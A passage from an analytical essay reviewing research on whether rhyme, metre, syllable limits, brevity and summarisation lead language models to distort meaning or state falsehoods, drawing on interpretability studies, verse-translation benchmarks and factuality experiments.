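Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the best-known experiment, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and found activity representing possible rhyme words, including "rabbit", before it began the next line. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write the line word by word and deal with the rhyme only at the end.

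To test whether this activity mattered, they changed it. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". With "green" added, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The middle of the line changed too. In the "habit" version, the man's hunger was "a powerful habit" and the comparison with an animal disappeared, as Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What's the plan?*

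*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers added a planned word, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of a sample of 25 poems. It also reports that the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

Later studies used open models, whose internals anyone can inspect, and distinguished two parts of planning. In forward planning, an early internal state determines the later rhyme. In backward planning, that state also shapes the words in between so they lead up to the rhyme.

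The evidence for forward planning is fairly strong. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme sound and first lines with another, then added that difference at the end of a new first line. Most models then rhymed with the new sound about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, got a similar but weaker result with Qwen-3 models. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of up to 60%.

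The two papers differ more on backward planning. Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked each model to supply the missing word. Every model returned to the original rhyme sound more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the line had led toward it. In a harder test, Hanna and Ameisen compared lines written while the model was being steered toward a new rhyme with lines written normally. Steering changed the lines, but the model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either kind.

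The results may be compatible, because a few words near the end of the line could explain an above-chance score. In most of the Qwen-3 couplets that Hanna and Ameisen examined, the model started the second line with little planning and used the first line's sound only near the end. They did find some planning of short phrases, such as "in the night". Maar and colleagues also found that the components carrying the rhyme in Google's Gemma 2 9B mattered mostly toward the end of the line.

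Few open models seem to store a plan at the line break, where Anthropic found one. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced the internal state at that point with the state from a couplet that rhymed differently. Gemma-3-27B then used the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although the researchers could read information about the rhyme there. Both models kept relying on the last word of the first line. Jacopin made a similar replacement in smaller models and changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without it. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where Anthropic's finding applies, not a refutation of it.

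### What a planned word does to the content

At least some of the time, Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a line to end on a word it has already chosen. Most of the open models seem to target a rhyme sound and adjust the last phrase to fit. In both cases, the rhyme helps determine what the line claims.

Examples from Gemma 2 9B show how much a change of rhyme can alter a claim. After a first line about a house of "sturdy, reddish brick", the model wrote that the house had stood for years, enduring "every trick". When Maar and colleagues steered the model toward a different rhyme, it wrote that the house had endured "sun and rain". In another couplet, a man who had stubbed his toe lay on the floor "in vain"; with steering, he was "quite sick". These lines are fiction and mislead nobody, but in a rhymed report about a real patient, the second change would add an illness.

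Anthropic describes the candidate words in Claude as on-topic, but a word can be on-topic without leading to a true sentence. "Rabbit" suits a line about carrots whether or not there was a rabbit. If a model picks an ending because it suits the subject and the sound, it may then have to make a false claim to reach that ending. The false claim could appear anywhere in the line, whereas a model that doesn't plan the ending should distort mainly the last few words.

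Planning could also help a model stay accurate. A model that considers both "rabbit" and "habit" before it starts a line can choose the one that lets the line be true, while a model that improvises may reach the last word and find no rhyme that fits the facts. The planning studies don't show which effect is larger, because they measured rhyme and wording rather than truth. They also tested models much weaker than the best ones now in use.

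### Whether models give up content without saying so

The third premise is the strongest claim, because a model that can't satisfy every part of a request can also break the form, keep the form and add a note, or decline. A chatbot can put a corrective note under a limerick, but a program that accepts only certain JSON fields may leave no room for one.

Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, studied how models handle requests with many conditions. They call a response an intent hallucination if it leaves out or misreads part of the request, even if everything it states is true. They tested seven models from 2024, none of them reasoning models, on samples from their benchmark of 20,068 problems, mostly with GPT-4o as the judge.

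On factual questions, the share of answers that met every condition ranged from 20% for Mistral 7B to 57% for Llama 3 70B. One question asked for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. GPT-4o listed Ferdinand Magellan, with a note that he was originally from Portugal. Magellan also died before his expedition completed the voyage. Another question asked for festivals celebrated only in England. GPT-4o listed Midsummer, "despite being widely celebrated in Scandinavia and Baltic States".

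Hao and colleagues conclude from such cases that models often appear to know when they are leaving out a condition. This is an impression from reading answers, not a measurement of anything inside the models. The word order allows a simpler explanation. GPT-4o wrote "Ferdinand Magellan" first, so the name was already on the list when the fact about Portugal followed, as it often does in texts about him. Levý describes the same problem in translation, where an early choice limits later ones.

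In either case, these answers fit the third premise only partly. The model disclosed the conflict, although it still presented Magellan as a correct answer. Many flawed answers dropped a condition but contained no false statement. When Hao and colleagues checked the facts, 84% to 98% of Llama 3 8B's flawed answers were accurate, depending on the topic and difficulty, as were 30% to 64% of GPT-4o's.

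The writing tasks are closer to formal demands. In one, models had to write a four-stanza poem with exactly seven words in each line and a different vowel at the end of each word. They often got the number of words or the required letters wrong, but such errors don't make what a poem says false. Claude 3.5 Sonnet met every condition in 60% of the poems, GPT-4o in 40% and Mistral 7B in 7%.

This counts against a general rule that models keep the form no matter what they sacrifice. But the poems had no facts to preserve, so we can't infer from them what a model does when it can't satisfy both the form and the facts. Extra conditions also didn't always lower the success rate much. When the number of conditions rose above four, GPT-4o's success rate on stories fell from 53% to 22%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on poems fell only from 60% to 59%.

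The best support for the third premise comes from tasks that leave out material the model needs. Hao and colleagues asked models to compare three articles but supplied only two. The correct response was to point out that one was missing or refuse. When the task was to explain how the articles related to one another, the models gave a fully acceptable response only 7% to 22% of the time. Some invented the third article and analysed it as if it were real, while others said that their version was hypothetical. The models that didn't disclose the invention kept the three-part structure of the request by presenting false information. A required field in a form could have the same effect, though in this experiment the request's false implication that all three articles were supplied may have mattered as much as its structure.

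### Creativity and accuracy inside two models

The three premises assume that distortion starts when no true wording fits the required form. A demand for creative writing might also reduce accuracy more directly, by activating internal processes that make errors more likely. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) looked for such processes in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

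To find the components that contributed most to creative writing, they replaced one component's output at a time with its average value and measured how far the model's scores fell on two story-writing tests. Then they made the same replacements for the ten most important components while the model answered factual questions. Several of these replacements raised accuracy more than nearly all of 200 random ones did. Answers stayed about the same length, and the models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, so neither shorter answers nor general damage explains the gains. In one case, Llama correctly named Mars instead of Venus as the planet with the largest volcano in the solar system.

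In a second experiment, the researchers compared two models' activations during creative and ordinary stories about the same words, then added the difference to each model's activations while it answered trivia questions. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.0% in one model and from 45.0% to 33.8% in the other. Subtracting the difference raised accuracy to 54.2% and 50.0%. The direction associated with creativity also resembled the one associated with wrong answers, with similarities of 0.74 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

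This is good evidence that creativity and factual errors share some internal mechanisms in these two models, but weaker evidence about formal demands. The factual questions required a word or short phrase, with no rhyme, metre or further length requirement, and the researchers changed the models' internals in ways that an ordinary request may not. Both models are also small by current standards.

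Another difficulty is that the creative prompts told the model to avoid the most obvious storyline. Given the words "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", for example, it was not supposed to write about filling a car. The resulting direction may therefore partly represent avoiding the obvious, which is a poor way to answer trivia questions because the obvious answer is often right. Hofstadter praised constraints for pushing writers past the first phrase that comes to mind, which may improve a poem but may also lead the writer away from the accurate phrase.

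If this explanation is correct, the wording of a request should matter. Asking for "a surprising and original limerick" about a court case should make the model more likely to avoid the obvious account of the case than asking only for a limerick, even though both requests require the same rhyme scheme.

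## Rhyme and metre

The studies of planned rhymes measured sound but not meaning. Research on translation into verse measures both, because researchers can compare the meaning of the verse with that of the source text. Most of this research aims to improve systems for poetry or songs, so accuracy is usually one score among several.

### Sanskrit metre

The clearest measurement comes from *Chandomitra* (Jagadeeshan, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), in which models turn English prose into Sanskrit verse. The prose is translated from verses of the *Ramayana*, an ancient epic, and the output must follow the originals' metre, anushtubh. A verse in anushtubh has four quarters of eight syllables. In every quarter the fifth syllable must be light and the sixth heavy. The seventh must be heavy in the first and third quarters and light in the others.

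The main method is constrained decoding, which here means picking the most likely token that fits the metre from the model's top 25 at each step. Fine-tuning on 8,306 verses was also tested, both alone and with the constraint.

They scored the results on 1,421 test sentences with two measures. Metrical correctness is the share of outputs that follow every rule of the metre. Semantic similarity compares the meaning of the English sentence with that of the Sanskrit verse. It uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score depends on the angle between the two lists. It is 100 when they point in the same direction and 50 when they are at right angles, which means they have nothing in common. The score's correlation with human ratings of 1,000 pairs was 0.66, so it is a useful but rough guide to meaning.

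Each cell below gives metrical correctness, then similarity. A dash marks a combination without a reported result.

| Model | Unchanged | Constrained decoding | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB 1.3B | 0% / 79.3 | 92.6% / 65.0 | 1.7% / 68.3 | 99.9% / 64.9 |
| IndicBART | – | – | 0% / 52.6 | 73.8% / 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% / 61.9 | – | 44.5% / 66.5 | 40.6% / 61.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | – | – | 34.7% / 65.1 | 43.8% / 61.2 |
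| Phi-4 14B | – | – | 57.4% / 67.3 | – |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | – | – | 52.5% / 68.1 | – |
| Mistral 7B | – | – | 43.4% / 67.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | – | – | 34.4% / 65.0 | – |
| Navarasa 9B | – | – | 2.1% / 63.1 | – |
| Airavata 7B | – | – | 0% / 49.8 | – |
| GPT-4o, with one example | 31.2% / 56.4 | – | – | – |

NLLB, a small translation model, normally writes Sanskrit prose. Its prose never fit the metre but had the highest similarity of all. Constrained decoding raised metrical correctness to 92.6% but lowered similarity from 79.3 to 65.0, about halfway to 50.

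Metre may not be the only cause of that fall. Fine-tuning NLLB to write like the epic, without the constraint, lowered its similarity by 11 points to 68.3, although fewer than 2% of its outputs then scanned. Adding the constraint to the fine-tuned model lowered it by only another 3.4 points. Jagadeeshan and colleagues don't report how the original verses score. If those average about 70, most of the fall reflects a difference between prose and verse rather than a loss of meaning.

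Human ratings suggest that some of the loss was real. Three Sanskrit scholars rated verses for 40 of the sentences from 1 to 5. For meaning, the fine-tuned and constrained NLLB averaged 2.1 and the fine-tuned Mistral-Nemo averaged 3.8, though their similarity scores differ by only about 3 points. Mistral-Nemo is also about nine times larger, which may explain part of its lead.

One test sentence describes how the radiant Rama looked at Khara, who stood with a mace in his hand but no chariot, and spoke to him first gently and then harshly. In a constrained NLLB verse, Rama speaks to Bhargava, a different character. The verse omits the mace and both tones of voice, and adds a woman and a mountain. Mistral-Nemo's verse includes the mace, the lack of a chariot and the gentle words, but omits Khara's name and the harsh words. GPT-4o's verse follows the metre and omits only the mace.

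A faithful wording in the right metre exists for every test sentence, because each sentence is a translation of a verse in that metre. The form alone therefore can't explain the losses, since the systems failed to find these wordings. Constrained decoding is badly suited to finding them, because it checks the metre one token at a time and never revises earlier ones. The earlier words may leave a gap that fits the three syllables of "Bhargava" but not the two of "Khara".

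The comparison across models is also evidence against a fixed trade-off. Among the eight fine-tuned models that follow instructions, those with better metre also tended to stay closer to the meaning. GPT-4o, which had no special training in Sanskrit verse, did worse than most of them on both. Enforcing the metre usually makes a given model less faithful to the meaning, but a more skilled model can do better on both.

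### Syllables and rhyme in songs

Song translators have to fit their words to an existing tune. For *MAVL*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 228 songs from English animated films, with official dubbed lyrics in up to four other languages. They judged translations by singability, sense and naturalness, three of the five criteria in Low's pentathlon.

Their syllable error adds one point for each missing syllable and two for each extra one. Similarity to the English lyrics again comes from an embedding model, but here 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. They first asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, only to translate, and then gave it the number of syllables in the original. They also built a longer procedure, SylAVL-CoT, in which the model divides the lyric into syllables using the recording, translates it using the film, and then counts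 and rewords until the syllable count matches.

| Translation | Spanish | French | Korean | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no syllable limit | 8.7 / 0.89 | 4.7 / 0.89 | 10.8 / 0.84 | 16.9 / 0.83 |
| Gemini, syllable count given | 3.6 / 0.78 | 1.4 / 0.79 | 3.0 / 0.75 | 6.3 / 0.73 |
| Gemini, with SylAVL-CoT | 1.0 / 0.77 | 0.9 / 0.79 | 0.7 / 0.73 | 2.6 / 0.70 |
| Official dubbed lyrics | 1.8 / 0.64 | 1.0 / 0.61 | 1.1 / 0.58 | 1.7 / 0.54 |

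(Each cell gives syllable error, then similarity to the English.)

The syllable count alone cut the error by more than half and lowered similarity by about 0.1. The longer procedure cut the remaining error by a third to three quarters and lowered similarity by less than 0.04. With a text-only version of the procedure, GPT-4o's error also fell by a third to a half, and similarity fell by at most 0.02. This somewhat supports Hofstadter's view that a writer who keeps looking can often satisfy a constraint with little loss.

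However, the dubbed lyrics, which professionals wrote, complicate the comparison because they had the lowest similarity in every language. The line "And there's a butterfly" in *Trolls* has six syllables, but a literal Korean translation has ten. SylAVL-CoT produced a six-syllable line that means "A butterfly comes flying". The flight counts as an addition, but it misleads nobody because the audience can see the butterfly move.

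Listeners' ratings also differed from the similarity scores. Cho and colleagues asked ten native speakers of each language how well the translations conveyed the sense of the originals. Google Translate had the highest similarity scores in all four languages but the lowest ratings for sense in three. SylAVL-CoT matched or beat the official dubs for sense in all four. The listeners may have marked Google Translate down for stiff wording rather than wrong meaning, and forty people are too few to settle the question. Still, a lower similarity score is weak evidence that a song has lost its sense.

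None of these scores covers rhyme. In *LyriCAR*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to translate English lyrics into Chinese. They rewarded the model for the right length, consistent rhyme and good translation together, and gave it harder lyrics as it improved.

| Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyme | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Rhythm | 0.48 | 0.70 |
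| Translation quality, as rewarded | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| COMET, a separate measure of translation quality | 77.4 | 81.1 |

The rise in the first three scores is expected, because the training rewarded them. COMET was not among the rewards, so its rise is better evidence that form and meaning can improve together. But Ren and colleagues did not train a version for translation quality alone. Such a model might have gained more, and the difference would be the translation quality lost to rhyme.

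Adding poetic style in a second pass has worked less well, at least with older systems. *Don't Go Far Off* (2021) took plain machine translations of poems from six languages and ran them through a program that rewrites text in the style of Romantic poetry. For each passage, the researchers generated twenty versions and kept the one closest to the plain translation. Similarity to a human translation, measured by BERTScore, still fell by 6 to 13 points across the six languages. The rewriting sometimes changed the meaning or added archaic words that didn't fit.

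### Invented words in Greek

Another way to enforce a form is to check the model's whole draft and send it back with a list of errors. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026), in *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, did this for rhyme in Modern Greek. They asked for short poems on themes such as love or light, each with a particular type of rhyme. A program checked the sounds, and the model had up to fifteen attempts.

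Without the checker, Claude 3.7 wrote one valid poem in 26, and Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o wrote none. With it, Claude 3.7 reached 73%, GPT-4o 42% and Claude 4.5 35%. Even a poem that rhymed well failed if it used the wrong kind of rhyme, for example with the stress on the wrong syllable.

Models have trouble with rhyme partly because they learn from spelling. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) found that models asked to pick out the rhymes in poems often missed pairs such as "praise" and "days". They also grouped words that only look alike at the end, such as "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone". Greek adds to the difficulty because it has several spellings for the same vowel sound.

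Some of the Greek poems contained words that don't exist. Claude 4.5 wrote *pyrafí*, apparently "fire-coloured", modelled on *chrysafí*, "gold-coloured". It also wrote *thárrama*, which seems to combine the words for courage and dawn, and *aioniména*, roughly "made eternal". A Greek reader could guess what all of these mean. Other invented words, such as *tsínglo*, sound Greek but mean nothing. Claude 4.5 often invented words, and most of them were understandable. GPT-4o invented fewer words overall and almost no meaningless ones.

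Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina suggest that the checker pushes capable models to invent a word when no existing one fits, and they link more invention to better results. The second claim is hard to reconcile with their figures, because Claude 4.5 invented words most freely and had the lowest success rate with the checker. The first claim remains a plausible guess, because they don't give counts of invented words with and without the checker.

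Correcting a rhyme can also break a poem's grammar or change its content. After the checker rejected one of Claude 4.5's rhymes, the model offered a line about a sweet dream that ends in *krató*, "I hold". The sentence needs *kratá*, "holds", as in "a dream that holds me", but only *krató* rhymes with *agapó*, "I love", in the line before. The checker accepted the verse because it tests sound, not grammar or sense. When Claude 3.7 corrected a faulty rhyme between the Greek words for "harsh" and "treasure" in a poem about light, it replaced the harsh world and the treasure with a wave of joy and some dark dreams. That does no harm in a poem about light, but the same kind of correction could remove the facts from a rhymed news report.

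*Deep-speare* (2018) describes an older program that wrote four-line stanzas using explicit models of metre and rhyme. A professor of English rated its rhyme and metre above those of human poets. The professor was one of the researchers but didn't know the source of each stanza. But the program's stanzas were less readable than those of simpler programs designed with less emphasis on form.

### The rhymes that models don't use

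The Sanskrit results suggest that systems lose meaning partly because they search badly. Matthews and Hamilton's (2026) study of more than a million poems, *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, gives another reason to suspect this. They had 16 open models write English poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects, then counted the words and rhymes.

The models used many different rhymes but relied heavily on a small share of them. Each model rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words, in 9,817 to 20,077 different pairs, counting only line endings within two lines of each other. The most common 1% of pairs (about 200 pairs for a model with 20,000) made up 31% to 50% of all the rhymes a model used, compared with 12% in a collection of human poems. The size of the collections may explain part of this gap. The human collection has only 1,442 poems, all published, and a larger one would contain more rhymes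 that occur only once, which would raise the share of the top 1%.

Other patterns were just as strong. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. When asked for a haiku about prison, one model began with "Cold stone walls confine" and a model from another company began with "Cold steel walls confine".

Albert Lord described something similar in *The Singer of Tales*, his 1960 book on Yugoslav epic singers. They composed ten to twenty lines a minute as they sang, using formulas, which are stock phrases that express a common idea in the right rhythm. In *An Annotated Reading of 'The Singer of Tales' in the LLM Era*, Varshney (2025) compares this method to a model writing its answer in a single pass, and says a model that can choose between drafts or edit them is more like a writer. A formula fits the metre and the usual situation but not always the present one, as when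 Homer calls ships "swift" even though they are lying on the beach.

A model that tries only a few stock endings may miss a true line that exists. The Mill Bridge couplet, for example, could have kept more of the facts with a different rhyme. The following version is also an illustration, not a model's output:

> The council closed Mill Bridge on Tuesday; to fix
> The cracks in two pillars, the months may be six.

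The second line is clumsy, but the couplet keeps the day, the number of pillars and the word "may", and leaves out only the inspectors. A writer who starts from "ten" and "again" won't find this couplet, because it depends on noticing that "six" is in the source and rhymes with "fix".

Matthews and Hamilton did not test whether poor search causes a loss of meaning. Their poems had no facts to preserve, and they did not check whether the poems kept to the form. A model has little need to search for an unusual rhyme when any poem about prison will do, and it might search harder if the poem had to include a date. Poor search is therefore a likely but unproven explanation for some loss of meaning.

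Stronger models may also search better, but most of these experiments used models that are now old. *Neo-Classic* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on classical Chinese poems by living authors, which the models were unlikely to have seen. One task was to put a poem's eight shuffled lines back in order, using the rhymes, the parallel phrasing of the middle lines and how the thought develops. Gemini 3 Pro got up to 36% of the poems right when the prompt included expert advice, compared with 48% for human experts. Models without extended reasoning got almost none. The task tests reading, so it can't show how well the same models would keep a fact accurate while writing in the form.

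### From lost meaning to false statements

No published experiment appears to have compared the factual accuracy of rhymed and prose answers to the same questions. The evidence on verse concerns faithfulness to a source text. Scores for similarity to the source fall in most cases when a system enforces metre or a syllable count, and the Sanskrit scholars' ratings and the Rama example suggest that some of this fall reflects real distortion of the source's meaning. The claim that verse also leads models to make more false statements about the world is an inference from these results.

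The inference has some support. A substitution like Bhargava for Khara would make an answer about history false. Glazer and colleagues also found an overlap between creativity and factual errors, which gives the inference some indirect support.

There are also reasons to doubt that rhyme and metre make models less truthful. Similarity scores fall when a verse omits or rewords something, but neither change makes a statement false. A model answering a question in verse can often choose facts that fit the rhyme and metre. None of the studies recorded where in the line errors occurred, so the prediction that they cluster near line ends is untested.

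In the nearest experiment on factual claims, *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) asked models for computer science articles published in journals, a condition that is hard to meet because the field publishes mainly at conferences. Without reasoning, models broke the condition 66% to 75% of the time, mostly by naming real conference papers. With reasoning, they tended to meet it by misstating the facts, and they invented more articles outright. The condition restricts the answer's content rather than its form, so the result doesn't transfer directly to rhyme.

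Reasoning may not always solve the problem. In the song experiments, extra steps helped because a suitable wording usually existed and the steps let the model find it. In the journal experiment, the models could recall too few articles that met the condition, and extra reasoning produced answers that only looked right. If verse works the same way, reasoning should help when a fact can be worded in many ways, but it may do harm when the fact is a name or number that doesn't rhyme.

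## Length limits in answers and summaries

Requests for short answers are routine, and developers often build them into products because short answers cost less and arrive sooner. Two studies from May 2025 have findings that seem to conflict on how brevity affects accuracy. In one, most models became worse at resisting false information when told to be brief, while in the other, a model's texts became less accurate as they got longer.

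### Brief answers to misleading questions

The evidence against brevity comes from *Phare*, a benchmark by Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions in English, French and Spanish, drawn from satirical websites such as *The Onion* and from ironic or misleading forum posts. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a French party, wins the elections. No such plan existed, but one model answered that Italy would send its Carabinieri under a secret agreement, and cited *Le Monde* as a source.

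The researchers varied the instructions given with the questions. In neutral prompts, they only told the model to answer, or gave no instructions. In concise prompts, they told it to answer "briefly", "in a concise manner" or "in a few words", but set no exact limit. They used four versions of each kind so that the result wouldn't depend on one phrase. Each model gave about 430 answers to neutral prompts and 446 to concise ones.

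Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged the answers by majority vote. If a question assumed something false, an answer passed if it rejected the assumption or said that the model knew of no such event. If the question was reasonable and only the satirical answer was false, any answer passed unless it repeated the satire as fact. For example, a model failed if it named yoga as the second most common cause of death in the United States, but passed if it named any other cause, even a wrong one. The score therefore measures how well models avoid being misled by satire, rather than how accurate they are in general.

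With concise prompts, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse, by up to 20%. They included all of the top eight models on Giskard's leaderboard for resistance to misinformation, which range from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 90% to Llama 4 Maverick at 65%, but only three of the other nine. One possible reason is that a model that seldom questions a false premise could not get much worse. That can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 2 came last at 40% and still got worse.

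Dora (2025) suggests in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that a good rebuttal needs space, because the model has to point out the false assumption and explain what is wrong with it. A model that must be brief can either invent a short answer or reject the question and seem unhelpful.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and lack of room can't be the only problem. The models could have given short true answers, such as the six-word "No country; the story is satire", but they didn't. The instruction may have acted as a hint that a short answer exists, such as the name of a country. If so, telling the model that it may reject the question should help. More room doesn't guarantee a true answer either, since the answer about the Carabinieri was long and full of invented detail.

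*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) describes a second edition of the benchmark, which added reasoning models. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted hallucination little or no better than GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reasoning models were better at refuting false claims that a user stated outright, but no better when the question merely assumed them, which is the situation in which brevity did damage in the first edition. The announcement gives no separate results for concise prompts, and the leading models of late 2026 are newer than any it covers, so it can't settle whether brevity still has the same effect.

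### Long texts and the facts a model knows well

The evidence that longer texts are less factual comes from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at the National University of Singapore, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. For each subject they changed only the requested length, from around 100 to around 500 words.

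A program split each text into atomic facts and compared them with a Wikipedia page. If the page didn't support a fact, the program ran a Google search. A fact that failed both checks counted as an error. On 786 facts that people had also checked, the program agreed with the human majority 89% of the time.

Factual precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. These differences are smaller than the program's own error rate, which is a problem if that rate changes with length. It may, because longer texts probably contain more obscure details, which can be true without appearing on Wikipedia or in the search results. Some of the measured fall could come from such errors.

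Zhao and colleagues then tested three explanations on the biographies.

The first was that errors lead to more errors. To test this, they made the opening sentence of each biography false and had GPT-4o write the rest. In one case they moved Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The rest of the text was 91.2% accurate after a false opening and 90.8% after the original one. In ordinary biographies, an error made the very next fact slightly more likely to be wrong, but had no measurable effect on the facts after that. A wrong birthday is a mild test, though, because little else in a biography depends on it. A mistake about someone's profession might cause more errors.

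Another experiment tested whether a model loses accuracy when it has a lot of earlier text to take into account. GPT-4o wrote 100 to 500 words on a person's early or personal life, then 200 words on their career. The career section stayed about 92.5% accurate however much text came before it.

The third explanation, which they call facts exhaustion, is that the model uses up what it knows well and has to continue with less certain details. To test it, they compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split equally between two topics. They combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when the model wrote about two topics. For early life and personal life, for example, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%. Going deeper into a single topic lowered precision even at equal length, which is good evidence for the third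 explanation.

The figures also suggest that the well-known facts run out quickly. If facts are spread evenly through a text and longer biographies begin with the same facts as shorter ones, the averages imply that the first 100 words are 94.5% accurate, the second 100 about 90% and the next 300 about 89%. On these assumptions, accuracy drops as soon as the model gets past the basics and then stays almost level. The sentence-level results look similar, with the first sentence 97% accurate and the second 92%.

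One of the paper's examples fits the explanation less well. GPT-4o's 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly dates his appointment as chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court to 2009, while its 100-word biography dates it to February 2010. The model had not run out of facts, since it gave a different date for the same appointment when it wrote less.

These findings cover only one model, from 2024. A newer model may know more about each person, and one that can search the web may not run out of facts.

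### Why brevity and length cause different errors

The two studies are compatible because their tasks differed. Every subject in the Singapore experiment was real, so GPT-4o never had to reject a premise, and even the shortest texts had room for a correction. Phare's concise prompts called for answers as short as a few words, and many of its questions were about events that never happened, which a correct answer had to point out.

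The news item about Mill Bridge can illustrate both problems. Suppose a user asks, "Why did the council demolish Mill Bridge?" A model with plenty of room can explain that the bridge is closed but still standing. Told to be brief, it may answer "Cracks in the pillars", which sounds informed and confirms a demolition that never took place. "It's only closed" is just as short and also true. (A format that accepts only one word makes such a correction harder still.)

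In terms of the earlier formula, a length limit lowers accuracy here because false answers fit it more easily than true ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 unrestricted answers correct the false premise and 20 accept it. If half of the corrections and all of the false answers fit the limit, 40 true answers and 20 false ones remain, and accuracy falls from 80% to 67%.

Suppose a user asks for 500 words on the closure. The news item contains five facts in 22 words. A model with no other source has to repeat itself, write about bridges in general, or add details such as the year the bridge opened and the name of its engineer. Of these options, adding details makes the text most interesting to read but is also the most likely to introduce false claims.

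A longer text can still be more useful. If a biography contains one atomic fact for every five words, the 100-word version has about 19 supported facts and one error, while the 500-word version has about 90 supported facts and nine or ten errors. Which is better depends on whether the reader can check the facts. A maximum length should be safer than a target, because a model asked for "up to 500 words" can stop when it runs out of facts it can reliably supply, but neither study tested this.

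### Scientific summaries that claim too much

A model summarising a text doesn't need to know the facts beforehand, because the text supplies them. It only has to choose what to keep. Some researchers consider this task largely solved, partly because earlier studies found fewer hallucinations in models' summaries than in human ones. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) disputes that view and points out that models used as judges may favour text written by models. Counting invented statements can also miss summaries that overstate how broadly a real finding applies.

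Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this problem in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The researchers looked for three ways in which a summary can widen a result:

- It can turn a finding about particular people into a generic, a statement about a whole category with no number or quantifier, such as "parental warmth is protective".
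- It can change the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one sample seems to hold everywhere.
- It can turn a description into a recommendation.

A text counted as generalised if its conclusions did any of these things. Two experts coded the texts, and a third coded 100 without knowing who or what had written them. Their agreement was high. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% were already generalised. The table gives the share of the models' summaries of these abstracts that were generalised under three prompts: a plain request for a summary, one that told the model to work step by step, and one that told it to avoid inaccuracies. A dash marks a combination without a reported result.

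| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |

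With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o widened the conclusions of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of three, while Llama 3.3 widened 71 and narrowed two. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but Claude 3.7's share of broad conclusions was twice as high as the abstracts', a difference that narrowly missed significance. The newest of these models date from early 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models.

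Peters and Chin-Yee also give examples, including Llama 3.3's summary of a trial that compared dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, with a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. Over 26 weeks, weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than the placebo but had no effect on body mass index. The summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in this group. It omitted the placebo, the doses, the duration and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added a general claim of safety that isn't in the trial's conclusion.

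Did the need to be short cause this? The study can't say directly, because it didn't vary length, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Llama's sentence has 18 words. The following version has 17 and keeps the comparison, the duration and the past tense:

> Dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes.

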